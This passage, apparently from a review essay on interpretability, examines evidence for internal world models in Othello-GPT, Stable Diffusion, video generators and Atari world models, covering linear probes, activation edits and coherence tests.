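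Li and colleagues then used the same edits to find out which squares a prediction depends on. They changed the squares one at a time and recorded how much the probability of the predicted move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. Suppose a move by Black would trap two white discs in a row. Turning the nearer one black makes the move illegal along that line, but turning the farther one black doesn't, because the nearer disc is still trapped. The predictions showed this asymmetry. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as expected if it had learned to predict good moves and not just legal ones.

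### Mine and yours

The original study concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a linear one in the same network by changing the probe's labels. Linear probes were trained to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Accuracy rose from about 75% with black/white labels to 99.6%. Always guessing the most common colour for each square at each point in the game gives 61.8%.

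A small calculation shows why the labels matter so much. Let *m* = 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *p* = 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. If colour *c* is 1 for black and −1 for white, then *c* = *m* · *p*:

| Whose disc | Whose turn | *m* | *p* | Colour, *m* · *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Black | 1 | 1 | 1 (black) |
| Yours | Black | −1 | 1 | −1 (white) |
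| Mine | White | 1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| Yours | White | −1 | −1 | 1 (black) |

Now suppose the activations contain *m* and *p*, and a linear probe computes *am* + *bp* + *k*, where a positive result means "black" and a negative result means "white". The result must be positive in the first and last rows. Adding those two results cancels *a* and *b* and leaves 2*k*, so *k* must be positive. The result must be negative in the two middle rows, and adding those also leaves 2*k*, so *k* must be negative. Since *k* can't be both, no choice of *a*, *b* and *k* works. A probe with a hidden layer can solve the problem, because *m* · *p* equals |*m* + *p*| − 1, and two hidden units are enough to compute an absolute value. The first study's more powerful probes may have been doing little more than this multiplication.

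With hindsight, the new labels are also the natural ones for the task. If every disc on a board changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same. To predict legal moves, a network has to distinguish the mover's discs from the opponent's, but it does not have to identify which are black.

Nanda and colleagues describe their own field's initial mistake as "projecting our preconceptions", and they illustrate it with gravity, which depends on the square of the distance between two objects. If a network stored the squared distance, a linear probe for distance would do poorly and a linear probe for squared distance would do perfectly, although both quantities carry the same information. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a representation is absent or complicated, because the researcher may have probed for the wrong quantity. Researchers who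 try many labels may find one that fits by luck, but luck is not a plausible explanation for 99.6% accuracy across 64 squares in 1,000 held-out games.

The relabelling also answers Mitchell's objection, because a linear probe is too weak to work out all the flips from a copy of the move list. Garg confirms this with his control. Under the new labels, the summaries without flips get 81% of squares right and the linear probe gets 99%, closing 92% of the gap between the summaries and a perfect score. Mitchell writes that she and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove the linear result.

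Linear directions made the edits simpler too. Nanda and colleagues replaced the repeated small adjustments of the first study with a single addition at each layer. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the mover's, they added the "mine" direction for that square. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction. They counted errors in the same way as the original study:

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors after the edit |
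|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Change a disc after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Undo a flip from the latest move | 1.69 | 0.49 |

The edit in the last row used another linear direction, which marks the discs that the latest move flipped. It worked less well but still removed most of the errors.

Researchers could also trace part of how the network builds the board. A probe can distinguish empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy just before the first attention operation and 98.9% just after it. The operation copies information about which squares have been played into the latest position in the move sequence. Some parts of the attention mechanism take information only from every second move, which separates one player's moves from the other's without reference to black and white.

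The evidence is less clear in the second half of the game. From about move 30, the network sometimes finds the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the full board. This happens even if the comparison includes only the squares needed to make each move legal. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler rule may often be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But editing the network's internal board still changes its predictions at this stage, so the network seems to use that board in addition to any shortcut.

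Othello-GPT does well by the conditions in Li and colleagues' 2025 definition of a world model. The part of the board that depends on flips is learned, since simple predictors on the move list can't recover it. It is probably emergent, because the output indicates only which moves are legal, which is far too little information to reconstruct every disc. The edits show that it is causal. The occupied squares, however, don't count as learned, because they are a linear function of the input.

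### Does the result hold for other networks?

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network and got nearly the same figures, about 76% with black/white labels and 99.5% with the new ones. They also trained smaller networks. One with a single layer chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could recover much of the board from it, but editing that board didn't change its moves as predicted. This is an example of a decodable state that the network doesn't use. A fairly simple explanation is that only one weighted sum remains between that layer and the output, so the network can't work out legal moves from an edited board. In the eight-layer network, edits at the last two layers also failed, although probes could read the board there almost perfectly. Four layers were enough for edits to work.

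The linear code isn't specific to the standard rules either. In *MetaOthello* (2026), Chawla, Hall and Lovato trained networks on variants of Othello with altered rules. Probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked on each variant, though somewhat less well on networks that had learned two games at once.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, wanted evidence that didn't depend on supervised probes. They argued that the probes used in earlier work can pick up spurious correlations. They also argued that separate probes don't show how a network arranges the information as a whole, so they miss properties such as which squares are next to each other.

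Seven language models were trained on the same two collections of Othello games: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full synthetic collection, every model's error rate fell below 0.1%. Previous training on ordinary language didn't help and often made the results worse. With 200,000 synthetic games, for example, Flan-T5 made illegal moves 21.2% of the time when trained from scratch and 45.0% when it started from its language-trained weights. Predicting two moves in a row was harder, with error rates from 2.8% to 6.2% even on the full collection.

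To compare what the models had learned, Yuan and Søgaard borrowed a method for matching the vocabularies of two human languages. They took the final-layer activations of two models on Othello games and looked for a linear map from one model's vectors to the other's. The supervised version fits the map using pairs of vectors from the same point in the same game. The unsupervised version works without these pairs. It trains a second network to distinguish mapped vectors from real ones, adjusts the map until that network fails, and then refines the map. The score is the average cosine similarity of the matched vectors, which measures how closely they point in the same direction.

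The abstract claims up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", which the paper explains as a model's ability to identify the right board positions after training only on moves. The similarity scores in the paper's tables instead measure how closely two models resemble each other. These scores range from 72.6% to 97.2% in the unsupervised version.

The similarity between the models' vectors is weaker evidence that they represent the board than Yuan and Søgaard think. Two models that receive the same moves and learn to predict the same continuations may end up with similar vectors whether or not either represents the board. The compared models had also trained on only 20,000 games, and their error rates on synthetic games at that stage were between 27% and 38%. The most similar pair, Bart and Mistral, scored 97.2% while each was making illegal moves about a third of the time, so high similarity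 evidently doesn't require accurate knowledge of the board. An untrained control or an edit to the models' internal states would have helped, but the study includes neither.

This method therefore doesn't really address the complaint about spurious correlations, since two models can share one. Nanda and colleagues' edits address it better. Yuan and Søgaard make some progress on spatial arrangement. In the examples they show from their two best models, the square whose vector lies closest to that of the predicted move is a neighbour on the board. But neighbouring squares also tend to become playable at similar times, which could bring their vectors together even if the model has no map of the board. The original study had a similar difficulty. The weights of its probes formed a rough grid when plotted, but so did the weights of probes on an untrained network, though that grid was more jumbled.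 Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg return to the question in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), using a probe that treats squares and colours as separate concepts instead of learning an unrelated direction for every combination.

The seven models do show that near-perfect legal play is not peculiar to one small architecture. The original result would have been less interesting if it were.

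### A favourable case

Othello-GPT is a good counterexample to the claim that next-token prediction can only produce surface statistics. It is much less useful for estimating what a model trained on the internet contains, because almost everything about its set-up favours learning a world model.

Othello's world has only 64 squares with three possible states each, nothing outside the board affects what happens next, and the rules are exact and never change. In the random games, a network can't predict well without keeping track of the board. Much ordinary text is predictable from grammar, topic and stock phrases, so we should expect training on it to put less pressure on a network to represent the state of the world.

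Data are also unlimited because a program can generate as many games as researchers want, whereas few situations that people write about come with 20 million clean examples. The network seems to need a great many games. In Yuan and Søgaard's experiments, GPT-2 trained from scratch had an error rate of 49.2% with 2,000 synthetic games, 13.6% with 200,000 and 10.4% with two million. Only the full collection brought it below 0.1%. Real games are scarcer, and the network that Li and colleagues trained on championship games made more illegal moves and represented the board less accurately than the one they trained on synthetic games.

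A board state that can be read from the network's activations is a modest kind of world model, even within Othello. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish tracking the state of a world from grasping the principles that unify many facts about it, and the probes and edits are mainly evidence about tracking. Mitchell doubts that the network's knowledge would transfer to a 10×10 board, as a person's would. Other work, such as *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), has found neurons that follow narrow local rules, and the network trained on championship games fails tests of coherence, so the board representation may rest on a patchwork of such rules.

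Labeling is also harder outside the game. An Othello disc has only a few sensible labels to try, and the first study still chose one that hid the linear structure. For a news story or a conversation, nobody has a complete list of possible labels, and no program computes the right answer for each.

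## The case for an internal scene in image generators

The closest counterpart to the Othello work is the study of Stable Diffusion by Chen and colleagues, and the philosopher Raphaël Millière explicitly compared the two in a 2024 essay. They don't match closely, mainly because the labels for the pictures are estimates from other networks.

### From 1,000 pictures to 617

The team generated 1,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4, each from a different prompt and different starting noise. They kept 617 after removing sexual and violent pictures, visibly corrupted ones (about 10%), pictures without depth (such as black-and-white comic art), and pictures in which TRACER found no prominent object.

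Removing the corrupted pictures was reasonable, because MiDaS and TRACER learned from natural images and label distorted ones poorly. But if Stable Diffusion has an internal scene, we would most expect that scene to be incoherent when the picture is distorted. The scores therefore mainly describe the network when it works well.

TRACER and MiDaS each labeled every remaining picture. TRACER produced a mask that separates the main object from its background, which Chen and colleagues treat as a two-valued form of depth. MiDaS gave every pixel a value inversely proportional to its distance from the viewer.

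The probes use activations from the denoiser's 16 self-attention layers, where each position in the latent grid can take in information from every other position. Chen and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each layer at each of the 15 denoising steps, or 240 probes per property. A depth probe computes one weighted sum of the activations at each grid position, using the same weights for every position. On a layer with a 16×16 grid, it has 1,280 weights. Chen and colleagues then enlarged the resulting map to the picture's 512×512 pixels.

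This design makes the probes very weak. A probe handles one position at a time, so it can't compare a chair leg with the wall behind it. If it gets the chair leg's depth right, the network must already have brought the relevant information to that position. Probes on the denoiser's convolutional layers, where each position draws only on its near neighbours, gave worse results. These began to improve only where the grid had shrunk to 8×8, so that a 3×3 window covered a good part of the picture.

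### A layout before the picture is visible

The table compares the trained denoiser with two controls, a randomised denoiser and the autoencoder (VAE).

| Source of activations | Step | Outline of main object (Dice, higher is better) | Depth (RMSE, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained denoiser | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Trained denoiser | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Randomised denoiser | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
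| VAE | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| VAE | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Training halves the depth error, which removes roughly three quarters of the squared error. The outlines are detailed enough to include people's limbs and chair legs.

The scores rise steeply over the first five steps and then hardly change. By step 2 a probe can outline the main object, and by step 5 another can recover the layout of a hotel room. Pictures decoded from the latent at these steps look mostly like noise to a person. TRACER couldn't find the object in them, and MiDaS couldn't recover the hotel room's layout until step 11.

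The failure of TRACER and MiDaS is weak evidence that the noisy latent lacks this information, because neither network was trained on noisy pictures. The VAE is a better comparison because it processes the same latents but was trained only to compress and restore pictures. Chen and colleagues trained new probes on its self-attention layer. These probes recovered almost nothing at step 5. At step 15, they recovered the outline fairly well but still did badly on depth. So a finished latent contains much of the outline in a simple form, and the denoiser's contribution is clearest for depth and for the early steps.

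With the sampling method that Chen and colleagues used, the prompt and the starting noise completely determine the finished picture. Its layout is therefore fixed before the first step, which helps explain why a layout already exists at step 2 of 15. How easily a simple probe can read the layout changes over the steps. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) follows the same process with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features. It predicts a picture's layout from these features and cites earlier studies that also found coarse structure in the first steps.

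### Moving the object from inside

To test whether the denoiser uses this layout, Chen and colleagues moved the main object inside the network and checked whether it also moved in the picture. They shifted the mask of each of the 371 test pictures in five random ways, which gave 1,855 targets. At each layer that they edited, they computed the gradient

*g* = ∂*L*(*p*(*a*), *d*′) / ∂*a*.

Here *a* stands for the activations, *p* for the probe, *d*′ for the shifted mask, and *L* for the error between the probe's output and that mask. The program uses the gradient to change each activation in the direction that reduces the error. The team did the same with shifted depth maps.

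For outlines, the researchers edited the self-attention layers in the second half of the denoiser during the first five steps. For depth, they edited all the self-attention layers during the first three. Editing for more steps made almost no difference, and late edits couldn't move the object, as one would expect if the layout settles early.

TRACER and MiDaS then labelled the new pictures. The median Dice score between the shifted mask and the new object was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the unedited picture. The median depth error was 0.63, compared with 1.02. The 0.46 is high because a large object overlaps its old position even after it moves. For example, a square 300 pixels wide that moves 105 pixels across and 105 down still covers about 42% of its old area.

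The edits had real effects, but much less complete ones than in Othello. They closed about 43% of the gap to a perfect outline and removed 38% of the depth error, whereas the board edits by Li and colleagues removed more than 95% of the errors. Some of this shortfall was unavoidable, because shifting a depth map leaves empty strips at its edges. Chen and colleagues filled these strips by repeating the nearest values, which a plausible picture need not match.

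A more basic limitation is that both edits move things across the picture, not towards or away from the viewer. A network that represented only which regions belong together, and not how far away they are, could respond correctly to both edits. The scores are therefore better evidence that the network uses a flat layout than that it uses depth.

The team also tested distance directly. They copied an object's depth map to a second place in the scene, and a second object appeared there in the picture. When they increased the copy's distance, the new object looked farther away. They made these targets by hand, so they have examples but no overall score. They also shrank the copy's outline as they moved it back, to respect perspective, so the smaller objects in the output aren't evidence that the network works out perspective by itself. In some pictures the distant object was also blurred, as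 in a photograph with a shallow focus, which is more interesting because nothing in the target depth map specified blur.

*Viewpoint Textual Inversion* (2023) found an input vector that works like a word in the prompt and controls the viewpoint from which Stable Diffusion draws a scene. When a camera moves sideways, near objects shift across the picture more than distant ones, so a generator has to account for distance to get the new view right. The paper's method for drawing new views needed 3D training data from fewer than 100 scenes, while competing methods used more than 100,000. This suggests that the generator already had much of the necessary geometry. But the vector enters through the prompt, so the result doesn't identify which activations carry that geometry.

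### What differs between the board and the picture

| | Othello-GPT | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| The "world" | the board after a list of moves | the scene that the finished picture depicts |
| Source of the labels | a program that applies the rules | MiDaS and TRACER, from the finished picture |
| When the state exists | already fixed by the moves in the input | takes shape over the denoising steps |
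| What an edit changes | one square, at the latest move | the position of the object or of the whole depth map, in the first 3–5 steps |
| How researchers score an edit | against the legal moves on the edited board | MiDaS or TRACER labels the new picture, and a program compares the result with the target |
| Result, with the unedited case in brackets | 0.12 errors (2.68) on reachable boards, 0.06 (2.59) on unreachable ones | Dice 0.69 (0.46), RMSE 0.63 (1.02) |

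The labels are the most important difference. The rules of Othello decide which moves are legal on an edited board, so errors are unambiguous. In the picture experiment, a network called MiDaS estimates the depth both before and after the edit. If MiDaS treats blur as a sign of distance, and Stable Diffusion has learned only where blur goes, a probe for distance would still score well, and an edit that moved the blur would also move the region MiDaS labels as distant. A cue shared by the two networks would look like a representation of depth. TRACER's labels are even less direct, since they mark what stands out to a viewer, which may not be the nearest object.

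Chen and colleagues edited the outline step by step and produced a series of pictures in which a motorbike visibly moves across the scene. The edits have a real effect, but it is unclear what the edited activations represent.

The difference in the third row of the table affects what "represent" means. Othello-GPT's input determines the state of the board, so the network's representation of the board can be accurate or inaccurate. When Stable Diffusion generates a picture from noise, there is no scene for its representation to match until the picture is finished. Its internal layout is therefore more like a plan for a picture than a record of an existing scene.

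### Labels from real photographs

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *DAG*, looked for depth inside diffusion models at about the same time as Chen and colleagues, but for a practical reason: to reduce distorted layouts in generated rooms and churches. Their denoisers worked directly on pixels and received no captions, so the depth signal they found can't have come from text.

Kim and colleagues predicted depth at each pixel with a small nonlinear network. Training it on 100 pictures worked nearly as well as training it on 1,000, so the depth information must have been fairly easy to extract. Chen and colleagues contrast this nonlinear representation with their own simpler, linear one. But Kim and colleagues chose a nonlinear predictor to get good depth maps, and its success doesn't show that a linear predictor would have failed.

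They then used the predictions to improve the pictures. One predictor read five blocks of the denoiser, and a weaker one read only one. During generation, they adjusted the unfinished picture so that the weaker prediction moved towards the stronger one. A second technique pulled the depth map towards those that were realistic according to a separate diffusion model. Together, the two techniques reduced a measure of the difference between the depth maps of generated and real pictures from 15.71 to 13.93 for bedrooms, and from 17.69 to 17.31 for churches. Because this method changes the picture between steps and not the activations, it doesn't test whether the denoiser uses its depth information.

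Kim and colleagues found no useful depth signal at the noisiest steps, from 800 upwards on the usual scale of 1,000. This seems to conflict with the outline Chen and colleagues found at step 2 of 15, but the two studies set different tasks. Kim and colleagues trained their predictor on existing pictures with noise added, and enough noise destroys the original scene. Chen and colleagues asked about the picture the network was about to make from the noise.

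Both studies took their labels from another network. Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, avoided this by using annotated datasets of real photographs. The annotations included the depth of each pixel in photographs of rooms. They added noise to a photograph's latent, ran Stable Diffusion on it with an empty prompt, and averaged the activations over each of two marked regions. A linear classifier then answered a yes-or-no question from the difference between the two averages. For each question, they trained the classifier on 400 photographs and used 100 others to choose the best layer and noise level.

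They did the same with networks trained in other ways. DINOv2 learns from pictures without labels and doesn't generate anything, OpenCLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and VQGAN generates a picture by predicting its tokens one by one. The scores below are the percentage chance that the classifier ranks a random "yes" pair above a random "no" pair, so guessing scores 50.

| Question about regions A and B | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP | VQGAN |
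|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is A farther away than B? | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 91.8 |
| Are they on the same plane? | 96.3 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 81.3 |
| Is one the shadow of the other? | 95.4 | 95.8 | 94.9 | 89.0 |
| Does B support A? | 92.1 | 92.8 | 90.6 | 84.1 |
| Are they on perpendicular planes? | 86.0 | 82.1 | 71.8 | 62.0 |
| Are they parts of one object that something else partly hides? | 84.8 | 84.4 | 81.2 | 78.4 |
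| Are they made of the same material? | 83.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 65.5 |

The depth result largely resolves the worry about MiDaS, since here a linear classifier agrees with depth annotations of real rooms. However, the score of 99.6 is less impressive than it looks, because Zhan and colleagues used only pairs in which one region was at least 1.2 times as far away as the other, and every network in the table scored above 90. They compared the scores with random guessing, not with an untrained network or a classifier given only each region's position in the frame. In a photo of a room, things near the bottom are usually closer, and an object's shadow usually touches it, so a classifier using position alone might score well on several of these questions. The networks' scores differ most on the question about perpendicular planes, where Stable Diffusion is clearly ahead.

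DINOv2's scores show that a network can encode this much about a scene without being trained to remove noise, or to generate pictures at all. VQGAN is the model in the table most like a language model for pictures, and it does worst on every question. But it also learned from far fewer pictures, so the scores don't establish that next-token prediction is the cause.

The weak scores for hidden objects and materials have two possible explanations, as Zhan and colleagues acknowledge. The network may not represent these properties well, or it may represent them in a form that a linear classifier can't detect. Linear probes of Othello-GPT failed until researchers changed the labels, which is a reason to take the second explanation seriously. The amount of noise added to the photographs also matters, probably because noise hides the texture of cloth before it hides the angle of a wall. The best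 activations for judging material came from photographs with very little added noise (step 20 of 1,000), while the best for recognising perpendicular planes came from step 160 and the best for recognising a shared plane from step 360.

Zhan and colleagues did not edit any activations, so it is still unclear whether Stable Diffusion uses the information it encodes about support and shadows when it generates images.

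### From depth maps to a shared space

A depth map gives the distance to each surface visible from one viewpoint, but not how that view fits together with another from across the room. Researchers can use video generators to test for something closer to a three-dimensional scene.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, ran real videos through several frozen video models and trained probes on the activations for four frames at a time. The probes predicted the position of every visible point in a single coordinate system, the depth of each frame, and the camera's movement between frames. The tests used CO3Dv2, whose videos each circle one object, and DL3DV, which has larger and more cluttered scenes. Errors are comparable only within a column.

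| Source of activations | 3D points, objects | Depth, objects | 3D points, scenes | Depth, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, one frame at a time | 0.559 | 0.209 | 2.814 | 0.534 |
| V-JEPA, a video model that doesn't generate | 0.439 | 0.214 | 1.576 | 0.613 |
| WAN2.1-14B, a video generator | 0.284 | 0.151 | 1.051 | 0.323 |
| Fast3R, trained on 3D reconstruction | 0.262 | 0.145 | 1.379 | 0.514 |

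WAN, a generator that had no 3D training data, came close to Fast3R on the object videos and beat it on the scenes. Fast3R had trained on the dataset that the object videos come from, but not on the one that the scenes come from.

These probes are far more powerful than the ones in the Stable Diffusion study. Each is a small transformer with four blocks that exchange information within and between frames. Huang and colleagues knew that such a probe could compute some of the geometry itself, and they included DINOv2 to estimate how much. Because DINOv2 processes each frame separately, any shared space recovered from its features must come from the probe. WAN's error on 3D points is about half of DINOv2's for objects and well under half for scenes. That difference is the evidence that WAN's activations carry information about a shared space, but it does not show that a *simple* function can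 read that information, as the definition of a world model requires. As in the Stable Diffusion study, the labels come from a network, in this case VGGT, although VGGT had every frame of each video as input.

Accurate depth maps do not guarantee a consistent 3D space. On the scene videos, DINOv2 had a lower depth error than V-JEPA but nearly twice V-JEPA's error on 3D points. This limits how much we can conclude from the Stable Diffusion study, because a denoiser could have an accurate depth map for the picture it is making without representing a scene that would stay consistent from another angle.

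For all the generators, the best activations came from the middle layers and from videos with a low, but not the lowest, level of added noise. Larger models were not always better. Going from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters cut WAN's error on 3D points by 23%, but a larger version of another generator, CogVideoX, did 2% worse than a smaller one. Huang and colleagues could test only models that others had released, and WAN's larger version had trained on more high-quality data, so they can't separate the effect of size from that of data.

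### Two kinds of network on the same games

Othello-GPT and Stable Diffusion differ in almost everything, including their data, size, labels and probes. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison. It probed a token-predicting transformer and a diffusion network that had both learned to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Both networks are world models in the reinforcement-learning sense, so the question is whether they also contain world models in the map sense.

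The transformer, IRIS, first uses a separate tokenizer to turn each frame into 16 tokens, arranged in a 4×4 grid, and then predicts later tokens. The diffusion network, DIAMOND, produces frames by removing noise. The labels came from the game's own memory, which stores the position of the ball and paddle, so here a diffusion network gets labels as exact as those in Othello. Zhang used 10,000 frames per game and the same linear probes for both networks. These are the R² scores for Breakout, at the best layer of each network:

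| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are not evidence of a learned representation, because a linear probe on the raw pixels does equally well. Only the ball tests for one, and the two networks get very similar results on it. In Pong, which has no bricks to complicate the test, both reach 0.97 or more.

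The raw-pixel control probably understates how much a probe can learn about the ball from pixels alone. Its score of −1.31 is much worse than always predicting the average, which suggests that the probe overfitted its training frames. Even the probes that Zhang trained on randomly shuffled labels scored around −0.5, which also suggests overfitting. A better-tuned probe might score higher on raw pixels.

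The two networks differ in where the information first becomes readable. In IRIS, the tokenizer alone gives 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position. The ten layers of the transformer, the part of IRIS that most resembles Othello-GPT, raise this only to 0.85. Zhang suggests that the tokenizer handles space while the transformer handles change over time. Labels for single frames can't test this. The ball's speed would be a better target, since no single frame shows it.

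In DIAMOND, a linear probe on the early stages predicts the ball's position worse than guessing the average. The score rises to 0.78 at the deepest stage of the encoder and peaks at 0.81 in the network's narrowest part, then falls to −0.27 at one later stage. A nonlinear probe scores 0.91 there, so the position is still encoded, but in a nonlinear form. In Pong, however, a linear probe on this stage scores 0.95. Whether a diffusion network's representation counts as linear can therefore depend on the layer and the game. The narrowest part is also not always the best place to probe. In Stable Diffusion, depth was easier to read from later layers.

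Zhang's interventions are less informative than the probes. Zhang pushed the activations in one layer of IRIS along a probe's direction and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Larger pushes caused larger changes, with correlations of about 0.97. But a larger push in almost any direction would probably do that, and the test didn't check whether the predicted ball moved the right way. The effect for the ball was also only about one sixteenth of the effect for the paddle. Zhang calls the method coarse and reports no such test for DIAMOND.

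These games would allow a much better experiment. A researcher could edit each network's internal representation of the ball's position and compare the frames it then predicts with those the game produces from the new position. This would give a diffusion network the kind of exact test that Othello-GPT passed, without relying on a depth estimator.

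## The view that models hold a patchwork of partial rules

A network can represent real features of the world and still lack one consistent model of it. Researchers who take this view accept most of the evidence from probes and edits, including evidence that Othello-GPT represents a board and that a video generator represents depth. But they doubt that these representations fit together consistently, and they suspect that each one works only in situations like those in the training data.

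On this view, a network gets its answers from many narrow rules instead of one general procedure, and its answers in different situations can't all be true of a single world. The first claim is about mechanism and the second is about coherence. The second doesn't follow from the first, though people easily confuse them. A network made of narrow rules can still be coherent, and Othello-GPT is close to being an example.

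### Narrow rules inside Othello-GPT

Each layer of Othello-GPT contains 2,048 neurons, small units that switch on for particular combinations of activations. In 2024, Lin and colleagues identified what some of these neurons respond to. One neuron in the second layer follows this rule: if the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, shift the internal board towards "yours" on B4, C4 and D4. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, by Singh, Wen and colleagues, extends this work.

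Suppose White has just played A4. It is now Black's turn, so "yours" means white. D4 is a centre square and always has a disc on it, so the row now has at least four discs side by side. Whether the rule gives the right answer depends on their colours:

| B4, C4, D4 before the move | B4, C4, D4 after the move | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| black, black, white | white, white, white | right on all three squares |
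| black, white, black | white, white, black | wrong on D4 |
| white, black, black | white, black, black | wrong on C4 and D4 |

In the last row of the table, White traps nothing along this line, so the move must have been legal along another one. The rule is a heuristic because it helps in a common case but makes mistakes that other rules must cancel. It also covers only these squares, so the same pattern one row down needs its own rule. Researchers call a network that works entirely this way a *bag of heuristics*.

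Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a series of at most four yes-or-no questions, to predict the neuron's activation from the state of every square, the last move and the discs it flipped. The trees predicted the activations of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer with an R² above 0.7. They looked for rules such as "C1 is empty, D2 is yours and E3 is mine", which makes C1 a legal move along a diagonal.

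Singh and colleagues then tested whether the network uses these neurons. For each square, they chose one pattern that makes a move there legal and a control pattern that makes the same move legal along a different line. They switched off the neurons whose trees matched the chosen pattern. For the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with the chosen pattern and 0.76% of positions with the control pattern. The effect is therefore selective, but a drop this large was uncommon even with the chosen pattern. They conclude that the network has other mechanisms that they missed, and cite work by Maar on circuits that track flips across moves and don't follow rules of this kind.

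These findings are compatible with Othello-GPT having an internal board. The rule about C1 depends on who owns D2 and E3, so it takes the board as its input. When Singh and colleagues trained trees on the board that probes decoded from the network, the trees did about as well as those trained on the true board. This fits a two-stage account in which the network first works out the board and then applies rules to it. The definition of a world model that Li and colleagues proposed in 2025 does not restrict how the network computes the state.

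A long list of narrow rules can also be complete. A move is legal if it traps discs along at least one line. The 60 playable squares have 960 such lines, counting each possible end square separately. A network with one reliable neuron for each line would implement the rule for legal moves perfectly, even though no single neuron represented the general rule. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't replay a 60-move game one move at a time and has to make many local checks in parallel.

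The rule about A4 is better evidence for a patchwork, because it is sometimes wrong. If the internal board depends on errors cancelling out, it should fail in positions where the usual corrections are missing. Such failures must be rare in random games, since the network almost never predicts an illegal move.

Work on chess counts against the strongest version of the claim about mechanism, that networks contain only heuristics. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero represents future optimal moves, and that in some positions its output depends heavily on these representations. But the network receives the board as input, so this is evidence about planning, not about inferring a hidden state.

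### Two tests of coherence

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests coherence without looking inside the network. It treats the world as a deterministic finite automaton, with a finite set of states, a set of tokens, and a rule that gives the next state for each pair of state and token. An illegal token leads to a dead end. In Othello, the tokens are moves, and the state is the board and whose turn it is.

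A model *recovers* the automaton if, after any legal sequence *s* that leads to state *q*, the continuations it can generate are exactly the legal ones:

*L*ᵐ(*s*) = *L*ᵂ(*q*).

*L*ᵐ(*s*) is the set of continuations that the model accepts after *s*, and *L*ᵂ(*q*) is the set that the world allows from *q*. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model satisfies this condition if and only if it always identifies exactly which next tokens are legal. But a model that is almost always right may still be far from recovering the automaton. They give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all the columns are full. A model that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of states.

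A smaller version, with two columns that each have room for three discs, is enough to explain their two tests. The sequences "1, 2" and "2, 1" lead to the same state, with one disc in each column. The **compression test** checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two such sequences.

The **distinction test** takes sequences that lead to different states, such as "1, 2" and "1, 1". Both columns are legal next moves after either sequence, so looking only at the next token can't distinguish the two states. But the continuation "1, 1" separates them: it is legal after "1, 2" and illegal after "1, 1", because column 1 would have to hold four discs. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that every pair of states in a minimal automaton has such a separating continuation. *Recall* is the share of these continuations for which the model makes the same separation. *Precision* is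 the share of the model's separations that are correct.

A model needs to pass both tests. The model that picks columns at random passes the compression test, because it accepts every continuation of every sequence, but its recall on the distinction test is zero. A model that treated every sequence as unique could tell states apart but would not recognise when two sequences lead to the same state.

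Real networks give every token some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if each of its tokens gets more than 1%. For the compression test, they draw 30 complete continuations from the model after one sequence in a pair and check whether the model also accepts them after the other. The pair fails if even one token falls below the threshold.

### Directions without a map

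The researchers' main example is a network trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "east". The researchers took the origins and destinations from real taxi rides and generated the routes in three ways: shortest paths, shortest paths with simulated traffic, and random walks.

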